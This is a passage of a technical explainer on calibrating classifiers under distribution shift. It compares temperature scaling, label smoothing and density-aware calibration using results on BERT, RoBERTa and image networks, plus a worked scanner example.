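Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, ran a similar test with text. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained language models with 110 million parameters each, on three tasks, and tested both models on familiar data and on a harder dataset for each task. The first task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, with SNLI as the familiar data and MNLI, which covers several genres, as the new data. The second is to spot paraphrases, with Quora questions as the familiar data and Twitter posts as the new data. The third is to choose the most plausible continuation of a sentence, and its new dataset, HellaSWAG, consists of examples designed to exploit the biases of pretrained models.

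On familiar data, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of the ordinarily trained models to between 0.8 and 1.1 per cent in all six combinations of model and task, whereas models trained with label smoothing had an ECE of 6 to 10 per cent. The table shows RoBERTa's results on the new data. The best temperatures were fitted to the ordinarily trained model, separately on the familiar and the new data.

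| Familiar → new data | Accuracy | Best temperature | ECE on new data, ordinary | ECE, temperature from familiar data | ECE, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | 91.2% → 78.8% | 1.16 → 1.25 | 3.6% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Quora → Twitter | 91.1% → 86.7% | 1.39 → 2.79 | 9.6% | 7.9% | 8.9% |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | 82.5% → 41.7% | 1.10 → 2.77 | 11.9% | 11.2% | 2.1% |

A fall in accuracy doesn't reliably show whether a temperature still applies. On MNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 12 points, but its confidence fell too, and the old temperature remained nearly right. On the Twitter posts, accuracy fell by only 4 points, yet the best temperature doubled. A temperature can still apply to other datasets, as with CLIP, whose best temperature hardly varied between them.

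Label smoothing helped most clearly on HellaSWAG, where it also cut BERT's ECE from 12.6 to 5.7 per cent. Temperature scaling could not help BERT there, because the best temperature was 0.99 on the familiar data but 3.61 on the new data. When temperature scaling was applied to models trained with and without label smoothing, the label-smoothed models had the lower ECE in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were both models on MNLI, where the shift harmed calibration least.

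### Better judgement or lower confidence?

A network can look well calibrated on harder data either because its confidence falls as the data get harder, or because it was already underconfident and its accuracy has dropped to match its confidence. The table adds two networks to the scanner example. All three have the same accuracy, and the last column uses one temperature per network, fitted on equal numbers of labelled scans from both scanners.

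| Network | Confidence, old scanner (90% accurate) | Confidence, new scanner (65% accurate) | Log loss, new scanner | Log loss, both scanners, shared temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.770 | 0.516 |
| Less confident everywhere | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.654 | 0.516 |
| Responds to the noise | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.647 | 0.486 |

On the new scanner alone, the second and third networks are almost equally good. With the shared temperature, the second has the same loss as the original, because it is the original with its logits halved, while the third keeps its lead. A fair test of a calibration-aware loss under shift would likewise fit one temperature per network on labelled data from both distributions, then compare the networks by a proper loss on further examples of both. The comparisons above fitted their corrections on ordinary data, so they don't show whether a calibration-aware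 loss would keep an advantage in such a test.

Some of the results from Karandikar's team do point to lower confidence. Fitting the temperature by soft-binned ECE instead of NLL usually lowered the ECE on corrupted images. The two versions share the same network and differ only in temperature. Since the network was overconfident on those images, the better temperature was almost certainly the higher one.

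Label smoothing in Desai and Durrett's experiments fits the same pattern. With it, RoBERTa had an ECE of 8.8 per cent on SWAG, probably because it was underconfident, and 2.1 per cent on HellaSWAG, where accuracy was half as high. A temperature below 1 should have corrected the underconfidence on SWAG, but the fitted temperature raised the ECE there to 11.4 per cent, and ECE also rose on the other familiar datasets. The fitting seems to have gone wrong, perhaps because it also used smoothed labels. A correctly fitted temperature would have raised confidence on both SWAG and HellaSWAG, and might have removed much of label smoothing's advantage on HellaSWAG.

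Networks can also be tested on foreign images, which belong to none of their classes. The AUROC then measures how often a network assigns higher confidence to an ordinary test image than to a foreign one, and lowering all confidences together barely affects it. In experiments by Kalampalikis's team, label smoothing reduced this AUROC from 95 to 81 per cent for networks trained on SVHN and from 84 to 72 per cent for CIFAR-10, but raised it from 72 to 74 per cent for CIFAR-100. Although label smoothing improved the SVHN and CIFAR-10 networks' calibration on shifted images, it made them worse at distinguishing foreign images from ordinary ones.

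*Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* reports the same measure, using house numbers as the foreign images. On CIFAR-10, focal loss had a lower AUROC than cross-entropy with both networks, despite its much lower ECE on corrupted images. MMCE had a higher AUROC than cross-entropy with both networks (95 versus 94 per cent, and 98 versus 90), so its gains on CIFAR-10 may reflect a real sensitivity to unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-100, MMCE made little difference to either AUROC or ECE.

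### Recalibrating for the new data

Supporters of post-hoc recalibration can argue that the corrector failed because it had the wrong data. If the developer can predict the shift, the calibration set can include examples of it, such as scans with added noise. But a single temperature is then a compromise between the original and shifted data. In the scanner example, with equal numbers of old and new scans, the best temperature is 1.5. It gives a confidence of 0.81 for the old scanner, about ten points too low, and 0.76 for the new one, about ten points too high.

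A corrector that can distinguish the two kinds of scan avoids this compromise. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* describes one such method, density-aware calibration, which Tomani and colleagues proposed in 2023. It uses the network's hidden features to estimate how densely similar examples surround each input, and sets a separate temperature for that input. An image in a sparse region could get a temperature of 2.8 while familiar images stay at 1. The method needs no labels at prediction time, but it still has to learn from its calibration set how much to lower confidence as density falls. It also cannot detect a change that leaves the inputs looking the same, as when doctors revise the definition of a disease.

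Labels from the new data solve both problems, and fitting a temperature takes only a few of them. With 100 labelled scans from the new scanner, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about five percentage points, small enough to reveal a gap of 20 points. The correct temperature lowers the expected log loss by 0.12, and estimating it from 100 examples adds back about 0.005, by the approximation used earlier for fitting errors. The developer also has to notice the shift and, if both scanners remain in use, know which one produced each image.

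Refitting takes almost no computation because it only rescales stored logits, as Desai and Durrett note. By contrast, *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* reports that training a ResNet-50 once on Tiny-ImageNet with cross-entropy took just over three hours, not counting tuning. The difference hardly matters for small networks, since training on the tabular dataset Covertype took 72 seconds.

Retraining on data from the new scanner could raise accuracy above 65 per cent, which refitting the temperature cannot do, but retraining would usually need many more labels. A calibration-aware loss can lower confidence before anyone has labelled a new case. This matters most when labels arrive late or never, and when a confident mistake does much more harm than unnecessary doubt about familiar cases.
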